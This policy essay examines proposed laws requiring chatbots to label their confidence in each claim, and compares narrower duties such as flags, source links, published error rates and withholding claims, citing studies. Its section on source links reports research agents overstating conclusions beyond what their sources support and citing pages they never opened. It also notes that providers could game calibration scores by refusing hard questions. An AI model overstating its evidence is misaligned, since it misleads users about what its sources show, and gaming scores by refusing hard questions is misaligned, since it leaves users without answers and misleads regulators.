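Suppose a hospital rents a model and adds its own treatment guidelines. Whether a 90% label is right then depends on both the model, which the hospital can't see inside, and the guidelines, which the developer has never seen. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) explains that duties under the EU AI Act depend on the system and on each company's role, and that developers of general-purpose models must give information to the businesses that build on them. A labelling law could similarly make the company that controls the final answer responsible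 for its labels, and require the developer to supply raw scores, test results and notice of any update. A business that used the service unchanged could rely on the developer's audit.

Nobody can guarantee labels on an open-weight model, because anyone can download and alter it. The law could apply to whoever offers the model to the public, but not to private use. Even a technical change such as compression, which reduces the computing resources a model needs, may require a new test. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) estimates that it takes about 2,000 questions to show that a model compressed by one popular method performs within 2 points of the original. That estimate is for ordinary test scores, and checking five label levels would take more questions.

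An audit costing $144,000 would be trivial for OpenAI but could put a five-person company out of business. The law could exempt small services, as California does for generative AI systems with a million monthly users or fewer, though a small medical chatbot can do more harm than a large one about films. Companies could share the test questions, but the main cost is checking the claims in the answers, which differ for each chatbot. Short questions with known answers are the exception, because one answer key works for every chatbot.

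Labeling every claim aloud would make spoken answers tediously long. At two seconds each, 25 labels would add 50 seconds. A voice assistant could speak the labels only for doubtful claims and put the rest in a written transcript, but many users would never open it.

An AI agent that carries out tasks for the user may act on a claim that no person ever reads, such as a wrong opening time when it buys a museum ticket. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that such a system should use confidence to decide whether to act, ask the user or stop. Other software would need to be able to read the labels, and the agent should keep a record of the claims it relied on. Even if the labels were well calibrated, that wouldn't show whether the agent acted sensibly on a claim with a 60% chance of being true.

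Labels can also disappear when someone copies the text. A chatbot's copy button could include them as plain text, such as "(90%)", but users could easily delete them, and a person retelling the answer would probably leave them out. Requiring everyone who quotes a chatbot to keep the labels would extend the rule from companies to ordinary speech, which would be very hard to enforce or defend in court.

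## Narrower duties that could serve the same purpose

A law could require warnings about doubtful claims without requiring a number on every claim. Of the five narrower duties compared below, providing source links has the best evidence of improving readers' decisions. But few people open the links, and today's links often don't support the claims beside them.

| Duty | What the reader gains | What a regulator can verify | How it fails |
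|---|---|---|---|
| Flag only low-confidence claims | A short list of claims to check | How many errors the flags catch and miss | Readers may trust unflagged errors more |
| Label only health, law, finance and voting | Labels where mistakes cost most | Whether labels in those fields match the facts | Dangerous questions fall outside the listed fields |
| Link each claim to a supporting passage | A quick way to check | Whether the passage supports the claim | Few people open links, and the source may be wrong |
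| Publish calibration and error rates | Help in choosing a system | The figures, by repeating the test | No help with any particular claim |
| Withhold or qualify doubtful claims | Fewer errors, with no effort | Errors in the text that remains | True claims disappear too |

### Flagging only the doubtful claims

Readers can take in two or three flags more easily than 25 percentages, and accurate flags helped readers in the Kamei study. Flags would also be cheaper to audit. Each topic would have two groups of claims, flagged and unflagged, instead of five label levels, so the auditor could check about 60% fewer claims.

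The difficulty is choosing the cut-off. PaperTrail, an interface that matched claims in AI answers to claims in scientific papers, flagged evidence whose similarity to the source fell below 0.55, where 1 is a perfect match. Martin-Boyle and colleagues chose that number by trying values on five examples, and kept it permissive partly to avoid tiring readers with alerts. That is reasonable for a prototype, but a company free to set its own cut-off could lower it to make its product look better.

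A statute could set the confidence score below which a claim must be flagged, though a company could still adjust its scores to move claims across that cut-off. The regulator would have to focus on the unflagged text, because readers may assume that someone has checked it, as they did with untagged headlines.

### Labelling only high-stakes fields

People say they care most about uncertainty in health and legal answers, and a law limited to those fields would be easier to defend in an American court. But it would be hard to decide which questions belong to each field. For example, "Which of these mushrooms can I put in a risotto?" is a cooking question, but a wrong answer could kill someone.

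Software would have to sort the questions, and it would make mistakes. If it recognised 90% of health questions, one health answer in ten would appear without labels. A user accustomed to labels on medical answers might conclude that an unlabelled one needed no checking. Providers could reduce the risk by labelling borderline cases too, though this would add some clutter.

Health answers may also take more work to score. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT searched the web less often for health questions than for travel questions. An answer written without a search comes with no documents to check it against.

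### Whether source links support the claims

A duty to link claims to supporting passages has a large advantage over a duty to state probabilities, because an inspector can find a breach in a single claim, while wrong probabilities show up only across many. The inspector compares two short texts, the claim and the linked passage, to see whether the passage supports the claim, and doesn't have to establish whether the claim is true.

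Most chatbots would now fail that inspection. Amani and colleagues studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and tested the companies' models directly. The citation next to a claim supported it only 30% to 46% of the time. Many of the other claims had support in another cited page, or in a page the chatbot had found but not cited. At least 15% to 20% had no support in anything the chatbot retrieved. On ChatGPT, these unsupported claims scored 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported. Invented links were rare, at 1% to 2%.

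In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues had 14 models write research reports. Among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a relevant page, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. More searching lowered the share of supported claims, which fell from 79% to 17% when GPT-5.4's limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150.

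An automated judge did the grading, and the software applied each link to all the unlinked sentences before it, so some links may have failed on sentences they were not meant to support. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites another test in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%. A regulator would need to choose the test before setting a pass mark.

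A source may also support only a weaker version of a claim. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) looked for conclusions firmer or broader than the cited documents justified. One report stated that a technique "fundamentally resolves" a problem that, according to the evidence, it only eases. They tested seven systems, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT Sol 5.6, on four sets of questions. In every test, an automated judge rated at least 22% of the system's conclusions as materially overstated. A human annotator agreed with only 62% of those ratings, so the true rate may be lower.

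This happens partly because the systems cite pages they haven't opened. GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% of the pages it cited and worked mostly from search snippets, while Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. A duty to link to a specific passage would at least make the system find one, though the system could still pick a favourable sentence and ignore the caveat that follows.

### Whether people open the links, and whether it helps

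The Pew Research Center tracked nearly 69,000 Google searches by 900 US adults in March 2025, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. When Google displayed an AI summary, people clicked one of its sources on 1% of visits. The true figure may be slightly lower, because when a link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, Pew counted any click on it as a click on the summary. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that people clicked ordinary results on 8% of visits with a summary and 15% without one, and that the gap remained after adjusting for differences between the queries. People may open sources more often when the answer matters, since many searches are too trivial to check.

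The number of sources may also discourage readers from checking them. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined Google's AI summaries for 3,481 medical questions and found that 327 cited nothing. The rest cited 8.5 sources on average, and a reader who wants to check one sentence would have to guess which page to open. A link to the exact passage would remove that guesswork.

Better design may not be enough, though. In *Seeing to Think?* (2026), the way a chatbot displayed its sources affected how long people read them, but people cited about 5.5 sources in their essays under every design.

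The best evidence on decisions comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), by some of the researchers who had tested hedges. They gave 308 US adults difficult yes/no questions with an AI's answer, which was wrong half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, three links, or both.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
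|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People accepted more wrong answers than right ones when they saw the answer alone, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Links helped in both directions, which few of the other displays tested on readers have managed. Chatbots normally explain their answers, so the last two rows are the realistic comparison. If the AI were wrong only one time in ten, adding links to an explanation would raise people's accuracy from 72.1% to 74.2%:

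0.9 × 79.9 + 0.1 × (100 − 76.9) = 74.2

The gain is small partly because 189 of the 308 people never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, those who opened one were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't, though people who click may be more careful to begin with. Those who clicked still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, even though the links led to real, mostly accurate pages. Some participants said that links made an answer seem more credible, so bad links could do harm even if nobody opens them.

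The PaperTrail study tested whether going beyond passage links helps. Its baseline interface let people click a sentence to see the original text from the paper, which is roughly what a linking law would require. PaperTrail also matched individual claims and listed relevant claims from the papers that the answer had left out. A confidence label can't show such omissions. These additions lowered trust from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but people didn't edit significantly more. Usability ratings fell by about 11%, and each new question took about 90 seconds to process. A law should probably require the passage link and leave more elaborate displays optional.

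Sánchez argues for such links in regulated work because the person who signs a report can check a source before signing but can't check a model's stated confidence. The argument is strongest for professionals, who have a reason to open the links.

### Publishing each system's error rates

Ratings for whole systems could help people choose between chatbots, as hygiene grades help them choose restaurants. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to disclose accuracy figures, but only to the organisations that deploy them.

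In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how people choose when they can't easily tell good AI systems from bad ones. Their 330 participants made 30 decisions about skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews. Each time, they could answer for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten systems. The good systems were right 90% of the time and the bad ones 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten were bad, depending on the group.

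Some participants saw no information about quality. Although they found out after every decision whether it was right, they learned little about how common the bad systems were. They overestimated the number of bad systems when it was three and underestimated it when it was six or nine.

Other participants saw each system's test accuracy. This disclosure was only partial, because a third of the bad systems scored well on the test but not on the actual decisions. People used AI about as often as before but chose better systems. They got about 1.2 more decisions right out of ten when three systems were bad, and 0.8 more when six were. With nine bad systems, the gain was too small to rule out chance.

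That is what the arithmetic would predict. With nine bad systems, three of them had high scores, and so did the only good one. Someone who picked a high-scoring system at random would be right about 34% of the time:

¼ × 0.90 + ¾ × 0.15 ≈ 0.34

The researchers expected people to be correct about 55% of the time on their own. With three bad systems, the same strategy would be correct about 81% of the time.

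A final group also saw the quality of each system's training data, so they could identify with certainty the one good system among nine bad ones. They still handed over only 58% of their decisions.

No popular chatbot is as bad as the bad systems in this experiment, and ordinary users rarely find out which answers were wrong. Differences between real chatbots are therefore harder to notice, which strengthens the case for publishing them. But a company could get a good calibration score on easy questions, just as some of the bad systems had good test scores, so the regulator should choose the questions. Erlei and colleagues also note that public report cards in healthcare encouraged providers to select lower-risk patients. A chatbot company could similarly raise its score by refusing hard questions.

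### Withholding or softening doubtful claims

Deleting low-scored claims makes an answer more accurate, but in Gemini's biographies it removed more true claims than false ones. Sánchez's document test shows this trade-off in newer models, some of which used up their search budget and had to answer with what they had found. The table, calculated from the published percentages, shows the effect of withholding those answers.

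| Model | Answers withheld | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 67 of 122 | 48 | 19 | 77.9%, 87.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 25 of 123 | 11 | 14 | 78.9%, 87.8% |

Accuracy rises by about nine points for both models, but Fable 5 loses more than four times as many right answers as the other model. The two would count as equally successful under a rule based only on the accuracy of the remaining answers.

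Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on the stakes. If a claim has a chance p of being true, a true claim is worth V to the reader and a false one does harm L, withholding it makes sense when

(1 − p) × L > p × V

For Fable 5's withheld answers, p is about 0.72, so withholding them is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 2.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. That is plausible for a drug dose but unlikely for a film recommendation.

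Qualifying a claim loses less information than dropping it. Singha Roy and colleagues gave two models the full text of the documents the models had cited and instructions to match their conclusions to the evidence. Materially overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Neither the documents nor the instructions worked nearly as well alone. The reports grew by 30% to 40% because the models added limits and conditions instead of dropping claims.

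A regulator can test the claims in an answer but can't tell from the answer which claims were withheld. To detect omissions, the law would have to require companies to keep deleted drafts, or require tests using questions with a known list of facts.

### The case for labelling every claim

A duty to score every claim lets readers decide how much confidence they need. A provider that only withholds or flags claims has to choose the same cut-off for a patient checking a dose and a student collecting ideas for an essay.

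Labeling every claim would also give people consistent expectations. Under the narrower rules, an unlabeled claim could be one the system is sure of, one on an exempt subject, or one the software misclassified. If every claim must have a label, a missing one is plainly a fault. The mushroom question would need no special treatment, although the law would still have to separate claims from opinions and advice.

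The best argument for showing labels to users may be the pressure this puts on developers. A company can prepare for a published test by improving on the subjects it covers, but it can't prepare as easily for labels on every subject its users ask about. Anyone could check those labels against the facts without the company's cooperation. A journalist, for example, could test a chatbot's medical labels one month and its legal ones the next. If the scores stay inside the company, only the regulator can check them.

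Most of these benefits depend much more on the scores being available than on printing all of them on the page. A law could require providers to score every claim and let anyone open or download the scores, while the answer displayed source links and a few flags. Providers would still have to pay for the scoring, and American courts might still treat the scores as compelled opinions. The page would still need a "not assessed" mark on text the system had not scored.
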